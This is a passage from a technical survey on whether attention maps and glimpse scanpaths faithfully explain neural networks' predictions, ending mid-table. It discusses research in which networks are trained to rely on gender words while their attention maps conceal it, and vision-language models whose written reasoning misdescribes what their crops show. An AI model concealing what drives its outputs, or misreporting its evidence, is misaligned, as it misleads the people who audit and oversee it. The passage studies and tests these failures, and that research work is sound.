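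They next trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. On SST, the weights varied surprisingly little. On diabetes, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied a lot between seeds, so an adversarial map that differs from the original is less remarkable there.

For the third test, they trained a whole adversarial network instead of searching for weights text by text. Its loss is

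TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where b is the original network and a is the adversary. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much that distance counts. A single set of parameters must now produce misleading weights for every text.

On IMDB, the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.905, about the same as the original network's 0.902. On diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that these results give some support to the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but say that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

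Finally, they transferred the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately and so cannot use context. If the weights are larger for informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
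| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on words that help predict the label.

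But this test doesn't show that the LSTM network relied on those words. The IMDB adversary scored 0.905 with its own weights, yet the same weights gave the simple network only 0.700. The adversary could therefore classify reviews while attending to unhelpful words, presumably because the hidden states at those words contained information from other words. An ordinary LSTM network could do the same to some degree, even if its highest weights fall on sensible words.

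The two pairs of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the explanation has to be plausible or faithful, and that their own adversaries should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. They mainly defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and as a sign that the network has learned something about which words matter.

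### How many weights must go before the decision changes?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the decision, and ignored how the hidden states relate to the words. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some applied attention to all the words of a text, and others applied it in a final step to one vector per sentence.

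They first set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. This usually changed the output more than removing a randomly chosen weight did, as it should if the weights are faithful. But in the networks with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, the decision stayed the same for at least 84% of the texts in each dataset, even though these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

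A decision can survive the removal because the evidence is redundant. If five sentences in a question are clearly about sport, removing one won't change the predicted topic, however faithful the weights are. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing hidden states in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared the number of removals with the number needed under other rankings. If another ranking needs fewer removals, the attention weights did not rank the most important items first.

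One alternative ranked hidden states by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and another by the gradient multiplied by the weight. In the earlier example with the pavement, the dog and the telephone box, the score was linear, so the gradient is a region's value and the product is its contribution. Suppose the network outputs "dog" whenever the score is above zero. Removing regions in order of weight starts with the pavement, which raises the score from 0.26 to 0.50, and the decision changes only when the dog is also removed. The gradient ranking removes the dog first, which lowers the score to −0.49 and changes the decision.

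Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in trained networks. In all sixteen of their networks with an encoder before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of all texts. The attention ranking did better than a random order in many cases, so the weights contain some information about importance, but the same network's gradients gave a better ranking.

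The results depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders and attention over words, the decision often changed only after most of the hidden states had been removed. It changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder that combined each word with only its nearest neighbours, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better. These results agree with the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found for encoders without recurrence. An attention weight is easier to interpret when its vector describes one word.

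An image encoder like VGG probably falls in between. Its features are more local than the hidden states of an LSTM that runs over the whole text, but each still depends on an area several cells wide.

### Training a network to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to use certain words while giving them almost no weight. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he" and "Ms", and added a penalty to the loss:

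−λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total weight on those words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the words have half the weight and 0.01 when they have 1% of it.

One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the original data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues made gender a strong clue by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians. An LSTM network trained normally was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention weight on gender words. Accuracy was 93.3% when those words were anonymised. With the penalty for attending to gender words, their weight fell to 0.08% but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The network therefore still used gender, although its attention maps no longer showed this.

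They identified two ways to do this. In a related task, the label was the person's gender, indicated by pronouns. After training the networks with the penalty, they set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, and the LSTM network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. Its recurrent connections had already copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A network without an encoder couldn't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were set to zero. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. A vector a hundred times as long with a weight of 0.01 adds as much to the average as an ordinary vector with a weight of 1.

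The manipulated maps were also convincing. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with each kind of map. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original maps and none with the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 compared with 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people is a tiny sample, but the difference in their judgments about gender was large.

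The penalty sometimes lowered accuracy. When each film review came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, the penalty moved the LSTM network's attention away from the review but reduced its accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Translation is a closer parallel to captioning because the network produces one word at a time and computes new weights for each. Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to translate image descriptions from English to German, and penalised weight on the English word that matched each German one. A mild penalty reduced this weight from 20.6% to 7.0% and lowered BLEU only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the weight to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6, still above the 18.5 for uniform weights, so attention helped even when it put little weight on the matching words.

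The same task can lead to very different attention maps, depending on what else is in the loss. This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces deceptive maps. The coverage penalty in the captioning network of Xu and colleagues wasn't meant to hide anything, but it changes the attention weights for reasons other than predicting the next word. Anyone interpreting an attention map therefore needs to know how the network was trained.

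### Why the weights can be interchangeable

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer an explanation for why shuffling often has so little effect. In a text classifier with a linear output layer, as in the pavement example, the score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get individually. If the individual scores are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the result is between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are. If they are 6, 0 and 0, the result can be anything from 0 to 6, depending on the weights.

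Ordinary training can produce hidden states of the first kind. The loss depends only on the final label, so training doesn't require the LSTM to keep information about each word in that word's own hidden state. On one news dataset, the individual hidden states gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887. Nearly any word's hidden state was enough to classify the article, even if the word was unrelated to the topic.

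Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. One method, called tying, adds a penalty proportional to the average of ‖h_t − e_t‖², where h_t is the hidden state for word t and e_t is the word's vector before it enters the LSTM. Another, masked language modelling, also trains the network to predict randomly masked words from their hidden states. The table compares these methods with ordinary training, using the additive form of attention found in the captioning network. The third column shows how many points the F1 score fell when they shuffled the trained network's attention weights, and the last shows the average probability from individual hidden states.

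| Dataset and training | F1 | Loss from shuffling | Probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, ordinary | 84.2 | 5.0 | 0.712 |
| SST, tying | 83.5 | 18.0 | 0.586 |
| SST, masked words | 82.8 | 15.6 | 0.630 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 88.3 | 13.4 | 0.625 |
| IMDB, tying | 87.1 | 43.3 | 0.533 |
| IMDB, masked words | 87.5 | 26.5 | 0.562 |
| 20 Newsgroups, ordinary | 90.9 | 14.1 | 0.811 |
| 20 Newsgroups, tying | 91.4 | 43.2 | 0.577 |
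| 20 Newsgroups, masked words | 91.5 | 66.0 | 0.514 |

Both methods made the predictions depend much more on the weights. They lowered F1 by less than 1.5 points, and on 20 Newsgroups it rose slightly. A heat map from such a network is more relevant to the output, because different weights would usually have changed the output. But sensitivity to the weights is a weaker property than faithfulness, since the word with the largest weight can still contribute little. Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are by no means foolproof.

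The problem may be smaller in the captioning network. Xu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, so training on captions could not spread the evidence for "dog" over all 196 region features. However, their LSTM can carry information about the dog from earlier words, so shuffling the weights at a single word might still have little effect. Image networks therefore need to be tested directly.

### Tests on images

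Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether the input with the largest weight supports the output or opposes it. Readers of a heat map usually assume that the brightest region speaks for the answer. The test removes this region and measures the change in the probability C of the original answer:

ΔC = C(all regions) − C(without the brightest region).

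If ΔC is negative, the network became more confident without the region. The region had therefore been counting against the answer, which is a violation. For methods that also assign negative weights, a violation occurs when the weight with the largest absolute value doesn't have the same sign as ΔC.

On VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about photographs, raw attention weights produced a violation in 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it reduced this to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and using only its size gave 25%, so both parts of the gradient helped.

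In the study's two transformers, which answered questions about images, raw attention had an average violation rate of 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for random weights. The input with the highest attention weight in these networks was hardly more likely to support the answer than a random one. In the other networks, most of which classified text, the average rates were 30.9% for raw attention and 42.5% for random weights.

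Other common tests can miss this problem. Liu and colleagues measured how performance changed as they removed or kept whole groups of highly weighted inputs. On some of the image networks, raw attention did as well as or better than attention multiplied by the gradient. A group can be important as a whole even if the input with the highest weight counts against the answer.

The 40% figure may include trivial violations, because a violation counts the same whether removing the region raises the probability by 0.3 or by 0.0001. The result can also depend on the method of removal. For example, the pavement would count as a violation only if we rescaled the other weights. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods of removal for a related reason.

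The comparison with gradients is also somewhat uneven. Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates, to first order, the effect of setting that weight to zero, which is nearly what the test measures. Attention weights are always positive, so they fail the test whenever the region with the largest weight counts against the answer. An attention map could still show where the network looked for evidence, which is how Kim and Canny interpreted their driving maps.

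Unlike these networks, which choose one answer from a fixed list, captioning networks produce a sequence of words. Sun and colleagues compared attention maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient methods in captioning networks with LSTM decoders, using two common forms of attention. In experiments that removed parts of the input, they found that these post-hoc methods revealed evidence that the attention maps had missed.

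Some of that evidence was in the text. Sun and colleagues observed that captioning networks sometimes name an object that isn't in the photograph because it often appears in similar sentences. Relevance propagation also scores the preceding words, and these scores can show that those words led to the error. Sun and colleagues describe the difference in relevance scores between correct and invented object words as weak, so relevance propagation can help to investigate a suspicious word but can't reliably detect invented ones.

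### Why masked images can mislead

Most of these tests remove something and measure how the network's output changes. The obvious way to remove part of an image is to paint over it, but if the network was trained only on complete photographs, a photograph with a black rectangle is unlike anything it has processed.

Suppose we cover the dog with a black rectangle and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Part of the fall may be due to the rectangle itself rather than the loss of the dog. Its sharp edges and flat colour produce new features, and the network might treat it as a television screen or an open doorway, which would lower the probability of "dog" by making another word more likely. Grey paint or blur would change the features in other ways.

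Masking the features or the weights avoids the rectangle, but it can create an unfamiliar context vector. If the dog's region has a weight of 0.8 and we set it to zero, the remaining weights sum to only 0.2, and the context vector may be much shorter than those in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to avoid such vectors, but here rescaling multiplies each of them by five. The context vector then combines only features from pavement, bicycles and shop signs, which may be just as unusual when the network is about to write "dog".

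Rescaling may not always be the safer choice in the captioning network either, because its gate can make short context vectors fairly familiar.

Masking the weights also leaves the features of neighbouring cells unchanged, and those features partly encode the dog. Masking the pixels removes that information but brings back the unfamiliar rectangle.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the results of three methods: deleting the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that some error remains. Another option is to include randomly masked images in training, so that masks become familiar. The results would then apply to the newly trained network, which may use the image differently than the original network does.

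Comparing two masks of the same size is more informative than measuring the effect of one. If masking the dog lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.6 and masking an equally large patch of pavement lowers it by 0.5, the masking itself probably causes most of the drop. If the pavement mask lowers it by only 0.05, the dog's region clearly mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a rectangle across a dog may disturb the features more than one on a plain surface.

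### A procedure for one image network

These tests can be combined to check the attention maps of a single captioning network. Each test should measure the log-probability of one word, such as "dog", with the preceding words of the caption held fixed, because a change to an early word would otherwise alter the rest of the sentence. One striking example is weak evidence, so the tests should cover several hundred photographs.

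1. **Fix the weights to uniform.** Train a second network with uniform weights from the start. If its captions are just as good, the task doesn't require selective attention, and the maps are weak evidence about how the network solves it. Then give the original network uniform weights at the word "dog" only. If the log-probability hardly changes, the map for that word cannot explain much.

2. **Mask attended and unattended regions.** Remove the 20 cells with the highest weights, and separately remove 20 cells with low weights. The two groups should have a similar shape and lie at a similar distance from the centre, where the subject usually is. Do this once by masking pixels and once by changing the weights. The attended cells should lower the log-probability more under both methods. If removing them raises it, they opposed the word.

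3. **Use a map from another photograph.** Keep the region features of the street photograph, but replace its weights with those that the network produced for "dog" in a different picture. Unlike shuffling, this preserves the usual shape of a map and any habit of favouring the centre. If the borrowed map works equally well, the original one says little about this particular photograph.

4. **Repeat with other seeds.** Train at least five networks that differ only in their random seeds and run the first three tests on each. A difference between attended and unattended regions that appears in only one network may be an accident of training.

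Kim and Canny's masking experiment on driving networks covers part of the second step, but it did not include a comparison with unattended regions of the same size.

The maps may also differ between seeds, as the fixations of the FoAViS models did, but this alone doesn't make them unfaithful. If each network's prediction worsens most when we mask the region it attended to, each map is faithful to its own network. But if the maps differ, no single map can explain how such networks in general recognise a dog.

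## Is a sequence of glimpses a better explanation than a weighted map?

Researchers usually have to remove part of the image to test an attention map, and the removal can itself disturb the network. If a model receives only a few crops, some of this testing is unnecessary, because we can prove that the rest of the image didn't affect the answer. But the proof requires conditions that many hard-attention models don't meet.

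### What the crops guarantee

Pixels outside all the glimpses cannot affect a model's output if the model takes its first glimpse at a fixed or random location, chooses each later location using only the glimpses it has already taken, and answers using only the glimpses and their coordinates.

If a pedestrian in a street photograph appears in none of the model's four crops, painting over the pedestrian and running the model again with the same random numbers gives the same answer. The first location doesn't depend on the image, so the first crop is the same as before. The hidden state is therefore the same, and so are the second location and crop. The same reasoning applies to the remaining crops.

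Soft attention does not guarantee that regions with low weights had no effect on the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and in Xu and colleagues' captioning network, the features near the centre of the grid depend on the whole photograph.

The guarantee only rules out pixels outside the crops. A pixel inside a crop may not have mattered, and the crops may not contain good evidence for the answer. For example, the hard-attention network gave its highest score to the wrong tile about 12% of the time on Pandey and colleagues' photograph mosaics.

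### How much of the image the crops cover

RAM meets the conditions, but its glimpses include wide, blurred surroundings, which count as part of the crops. On 60 × 60 images, the widest patch is 48 pixels wide and can cover 64% of the image. On 100 × 100 images, Mnih and colleagues used four patches instead of three, so the widest is 96 pixels wide and can cover 92%. Coverage is lower near the edges, and a glimpse centred exactly on a corner covers 16% of the smaller image or 23% of the larger one.

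A few glimpses can cover almost the whole image. Suppose a 60 × 60 image gets two glimpses, one centred 24 pixels from the top and left edges and the other 36 pixels from both. Their widest patches together cover 92% of the image, so the guarantee applies only to two small squares in opposite corners. In the ball-catching game, the widest patch is 24 pixels wide, the same as the screen, so a central glimpse covers the whole screen.

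RAM therefore doesn't entirely avoid looking at clutter when it takes glimpses near the middle of the image. Most of the clutter is in the glimpse, although on the larger images the widest patch reduces an 8 × 8 fragment to roughly a single number. The model receives some information about the clutter but doesn't process it in detail.

The guarantee is much more useful in the test on 28 × 28 digits, where each glimpse is a single 8 × 8 patch. Six glimpses cover at most 49% of the image, so at least 51% of it cannot have affected the answer.

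A scanpath drawn as dots and lines does not show this difference. Mnih and colleagues also print each glimpse next to the path, with the blurred surroundings enlarged to their original size, so the reader gets a much better idea of what the network received.

### Choosing locations from the whole image

DRAM fails the conditions at the first step, because it chooses its first location from a coarse copy of the whole image. If we paint over the pedestrian, the first glimpse may move, and the later ones may move as a result.

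Ba and colleagues keep the coarse copy away from the classifier so that the model can't guess the label from the blur. This separation preserves a weaker guarantee, that pixels outside the crops can affect the answer only by changing the glimpse locations. An experimenter can measure this effect by painting over the pedestrian and running DRAM twice, once with the original locations and once letting the policy choose again. The first run must give the original answer, so any change in the second comes from the new locations.

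Saccader also chooses its locations from the whole image, but at full resolution. *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification* (Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon, 2021) reports that it uses about 19.5 billion operations per image, whether it attends to 2 locations or 30. A comparable convolutional network that processes the whole image uses 18.4 billion. Saccader's small crops are therefore a poor measure of how much of the image it processed.

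### When the location gives away the answer

The weaker guarantee allows information to reach the classifier through the coordinates. Suppose the coarse view is good enough to tell cats from dogs 95% of the time. The policy selects a crop at the left edge of the image when the coarse view suggests a cat and at the right edge when it suggests a dog. The classifier uses only the horizontal coordinate and outputs "cat" if it is negative. The model is 95% accurate even though its crops may show only background.

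DRAM's glimpse network could in principle ignore what a crop shows and pass on only its location. The network multiplies a vector computed from the crop by a vector computed from the coordinates, entry by entry. If the first vector were the same for every crop, the product would depend only on the coordinates. The reward wouldn't discourage this, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

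The coordinates could also distinguish many more than two classes. When DRAM identified pairs of digits, the random noise in its locations had a standard deviation of about 0.6 pixels, so the classifier could easily distinguish positions 4 pixels apart. A 40 × 40 pixel area contains 100 such positions, which is more than enough to give each of the 55 possible pairs its own position.

There is no evidence that DRAM learned such a code. Removing the coarse view raised its error rate on this task by only two percentage points, so ordinary glimpses are enough for most of its accuracy. RAM would gain nothing from one because its policy and classifier use the same hidden state.

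*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a closely related kind of model does learn codes. In these models, a selector network receives the whole input and chooses a few features, such as pixels. A predictor network must then predict the label from those features alone. The two networks train together, and the selected features are supposed to explain the prediction.

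One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, but its position can indicate which digit the selector recognised. For example, the selector could select one position for all images of a 3 and another for all images of a 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal, with at most one feature selected per input, when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature.

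To detect such codes, they train a separate network, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the pixels, so it has to learn from the pixels' values and not from which pixels were chosen. EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate on L2X's selections, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X's own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is also close to guessing.

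Training a new network on the selected pixels would not have revealed the problem, because the new network could learn the same code. It is therefore not enough to show that a second network, trained on a model's crops and their coordinates, can also classify the images.

These selectors receive the whole image in full detail and can choose any pixel, so they have more opportunity to learn a code than a policy with a blurred view and four glimpses. To check a glimpse model directly, an experimenter can record the coordinates and crops from a cat image and a dog image, then give the classifier the coordinates from one with the crops from the other. The table shows what two extreme models would output.

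| Crops from | Coordinates from | Model that uses the crops | Model that uses the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Cat | Dog | Cat | Dog |

Real models will usually fall somewhere in between. Coordinates also help a model interpret a crop, so mismatched coordinates could lower accuracy even if the locations don't encode the label. Swapping coordinates between two cat images provides a control. If that rarely changes the answer but swapping them between a cat image and a dog image often does, the locations probably encode the label.

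In an experiment that resembles EVAL-X, Hassler and colleagues gave FoAViS's learned fixations to a network trained on random locations. On the scattered digits, this network was almost as accurate as the one trained with the policy. It could not have learned a code from the policy, so nearly all of its accuracy must have come from the contents of the glimpses.

### What a scanpath leaves out

Even if the guarantee holds and the locations don't encode the label, a scanpath doesn't show which part of a crop mattered. A crop 77 pixels wide covers about 12% of a 224 × 224 photograph, which is enough for a dog's head, its collar and some of the pavement. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them could still do so if the crop contains both the wolf and the snow. In the brain scans of Wood and colleagues, each glimpse contains 64,000 voxels, so "it looked at the hippocampus" is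 a loose description of the evidence. To be more precise, researchers would have to mask parts of the crop or use gradients, which brings back the problems of post-hoc explanation.

A scanpath also doesn't show which crops mattered most or whether they supported the answer. When FoAViS changed its answer from "lion" to "grey fox", the scanpath didn't show that the first glimpse had supported "lion" and the later ones had not. A plot of the class probabilities after each glimpse does show this, so it is worth printing next to the path. The plot is less reliable for a model like RAM, whose classifier was trained to answer only after the last glimpse.

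An explanation can omit the reason for choosing a location. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, might determine whether cardiac imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector that receives the troponin value as input can use it to select the more informative image for each patient without selecting the value itself. The explanation then includes the image but not the measurement that made it relevant.

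They tested this with artificial data in which one feature determined which of two groups of features produced the label. That feature mattered in every example, but three methods that train the selector and predictor together selected it in only 24% to 62% of examples, depending on the method and dataset. Their method, REAL-X, always selected it. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, so the predictor can't infer the missing feature from the selector's choices.

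In DRAM, the coarse view can play the same role as the troponin value. If a bicycle's blurred outline leads the policy to a dog beside it, the crops may show only the dog. In RAM, whatever guided the search must be in the earlier glimpses, but the scanpath doesn't identify it.

Attention maps don't show why the network chose its weights either. They rank regions by weight, which a scanpath doesn't, but they can't rule out any region completely. A scanpath is therefore better evidence about what the network didn't use, provided the crops are small and the rest of the image can't affect the answer in some other way. Neither is enough to identify the most important region among those the network did use.

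### Training each crop to support the answer

Papadopoulos and colleagues address part of this problem with TNet, which they train to predict the label from each crop on its own. TNet is not recurrent, but its training method could also help recurrent models. For ImageNet, it processes a coarse 77 × 77 copy of the whole photograph and scores 25 overlapping regions. It samples a few of these regions, crops them from the original photograph and processes them with the same encoder. It then adds information about each crop's position, averages the vectors from the crops and the coarse copy, and classifies the average.

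TNet also makes a separate prediction from each crop's vector to avoid rewarding locations that missed the object. These predictions have their own classification loss, and each location gets a second reward that depends on whether the prediction from its crop alone is correct.

With three crops and the weights used for ImageNet, the log-probability gradient of location k is multiplied by approximately

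0.3(R − b) + (0.7/3)(R_k − b),

leaving out a common factor. R is 1 if the combined answer is correct, R_k is 1 if crop k gives the correct answer alone, and b is the baseline. Suppose the combined answer is correct and b is 0.6. A crop that also succeeds alone gets 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21, so its location becomes more likely. A crop that fails alone gets 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02, so its location becomes slightly less likely even though the model answered correctly.

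The table shows TNet's accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. For the last column, Papadopoulos and colleagues left the coarse copy out of the average when they tested the trained model.

| Crops | Per-crop training | No per-crop training | Per-crop training, crops only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.29 | – | – |
| 1 | 73.12 | 65.21 | – |
| 2 | 74.12 | – | 67.95 |
| 3 | 74.41 | 67.33 | 69.66 |
| 5 | 74.62 | 68.55 | 71.05 |

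With two crops, TNet was slightly more accurate than a similar convolutional network that processed the whole photograph (73.42%), and used less than a third of the computation. A version of Saccader with a similar encoder reached 70.31% with six locations, although Saccader's best published result is higher.

Removing the per-crop training lowered accuracy by six to eight percentage points, but not necessarily because the policy chose worse locations. The separate predictions also train the encoder on several crops of each photograph, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this works somewhat like data augmentation. The ablation removed the extra classification loss and the extra rewards together, so it can't separate their effects.

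Five crops alone gave 71.05% accuracy, so they usually contain strong evidence for the label. But TNet's answer also uses the coarse copy, which alone gives 67.29%. The classifier receives information from the whole photograph directly, so TNet has neither the full guarantee nor DRAM's weaker one. Papadopoulos and colleagues call its predictions "inherently interpretable", which seems too strong for this design.

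Averaging the vectors has one advantage over a recurrent network when the final classifier is linear. The score is then the average of the scores that the coarse copy and the crops would get individually, so we can calculate how much each one contributed. For two collections of bird photographs, Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced the plain average with one that uses learned weights, and presented the weights as part of the explanation. A crop's contribution then depends on both its weight and its individual score, as in soft attention.

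The locations may also reflect the dataset more than the individual image. On a collection of satellite photographs, TNet looked mostly at the centre, where nearly all the objects of interest were. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the policy therefore did not respond to changes in content. Accuracy rose from 47.79% with the coarse view alone to 71.46% with two crops, so the crops did contain important evidence, but their locations explained very little about any particular photograph.

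### Vision-language models that request crops

Some vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 answer questions by requesting enlarged crops, but they also keep the whole image as input, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested such models on V*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. Replacing the crops with others from the wrong place lowered accuracy by only 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, while inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered it by 13.09 and 8.20 points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced only the first crop and checked what the models wrote next. DeepEyes described the target as visible in 98.8% of the crops that didn't contain it. CodeV, which was trained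 to crop the right region, reported the target missing from 87.9% of the crops that did contain it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore crops because they can answer many training questions without them. They therefore trained a model on questions where the correct crop improved its accuracy. For 94.5% of crops, this model correctly reported whether the target was present. Liu and colleagues instead rewarded crops that were small but sufficient for another model to answer the question, which is similar to TNet's per-crop training. On V*, their model's crops were sufficient in 75.92% of cases, compared with 40.98% for Pixel-Reasoner. Even so, replacing the crops with misplaced ones lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 points, so a crop can contain enough evidence for the answer without the model depending on it.

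## Do these models look where people look?

Researchers often judge attention maps and scanpaths by comparing them with where people look in the same images. Good agreement makes a map look trustworthy, but it is easy to achieve because people tend to look near the centre of a photograph.

### Recording human attention

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where on a screen someone is looking, many times a second. Researchers group these points into fixations, the places where the gaze rests. In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) did this for Gaze-CIFAR-10, a collection of eye movements from people recognising small photographs. They treated points within a radius of 15 pixels as one fixation and kept exactly twelve fixations per recording, because the models they tested took twelve glimpses. The people viewed the photographs enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while the models processed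 the 32 × 32 originals.

Eye tracking is expensive at scale, so Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, had people use a mouse to sharpen parts of blurred photographs instead. Each participant saw a question about the photograph and the correct answer, and sharpened as few regions as possible to make the question answerable. About 800 online workers produced maps of the sharpened regions for almost 60,000 questions.

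Other people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened photographs with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly all the evidence people needed. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when the maps came from participants who had not been shown the correct answer. For example, someone counting players might find two and stop before uncovering the third.

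A record of the regions people uncover shows only what they deliberately chose as evidence, while an eye tracker also records glances at places that turned out not to matter.

### Measuring agreement

Das and colleagues compare human and model attention maps using rank correlation. They shrink both maps to 14 × 14 cells, rank the 196 cells of each by brightness, and correlate the ranks. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Only the order matters, so a nearly uniform map can score as well as one with 90% of its weight on a single cell.

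Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) compares a map with a set of fixations. It rescales the map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values at the fixations. Suppose a map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its values at two fixations are 0.5 and 0.3. The rescaled values are 3 and 1, so the NSS is 2. Random fixations score about 0. AUC is the probability that the map gives a fixated point a higher value than some other point, and its chance level is 0.5.

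None of these measures takes the order of fixations into account. Dynamic time warping (DTW) does, by pairing the fixations of two scanpaths in sequence. One fixation can pair with several in the other scanpath. If d(i, j) is the distance between the person's fixation i and the model's fixation j, the cheapest pairing up to that point costs

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

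The score is the cost at the end of both scanpaths, and a lower score means a closer match. ScanMatch also compares sequences, but it converts each scanpath into a string of labels for the places visited and aligns the strings, much as biologists align DNA. Identical scanpaths score 1.

### Why the centre scores well

Suppose the street photograph is 100 pixels wide and the dog stands to the right of the middle. A person fixates horizontal positions 50, 70 and 60. One model also starts in the middle but moves left towards the telephone box, fixating 50, 35 and 45. Another model stays at 50 for all three fixations. When each model's fixations are paired with the person's to give the smallest total distance, that total is 0 + 35 + 15 = 50 for the first model and 0 + 20 + 10 = 30 for the second. The motionless model appears more human, although its fixations don't depend on the photograph.

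Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi found the same thing with real data in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026). They scored two fixed policies against the human scanpaths in Gaze-CIFAR-10 and compared each human scanpath with itself.

| Scanpath | DTW | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same human scanpath | 0.003 | 1.000 | 6.052 | 0.995 |
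| Always the centre | 702.24 | 0.300 | 1.145 | 0.652 |
| Always a corner | 2,023.87 | 0.013 | −0.053 | 0.541 |

To correct for the centre's advantage, they developed the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS). It first rescales each measure so that the corner policy gets 0 and the human scanpath gets 1. On DTW, the always-centre policy then gets

(2,023.87 − 702.24)/(2,023.87 − 0.003) = 0.65.

Next it subtracts the centre's value from the model's, so a model with 0.70 on DTW keeps only 0.05. The full score is

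GCS = ¼ Σ_m (x_m − c_m) + 0.1s,

where x_m and c_m are the rescaled values of the model and the always-centre policy on measure m. The number s, between 0 and 1, indicates how closely the model's movements resemble human ones in path length, jump size, coverage and similar statistics.

Because the movement term is never negative, a model can have a positive GCS even if it has a worse average over the four measures than a policy that always fixates the centre. The top of the scale is also unrealistic, because two people looking at the same photograph would not produce identical scanpaths.

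### Early comparisons with people

Das and colleagues compared their human maps with those of two networks that answer questions about photographs. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) processes the question with an LSTM and then attends to the image twice. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), the most accurate model at the time, produces maps for words, phrases and the whole question. The table also includes a saliency model that other researchers had trained to predict where people look when they have no task.

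| Map | Rank correlation, all human maps | Rank correlation, human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
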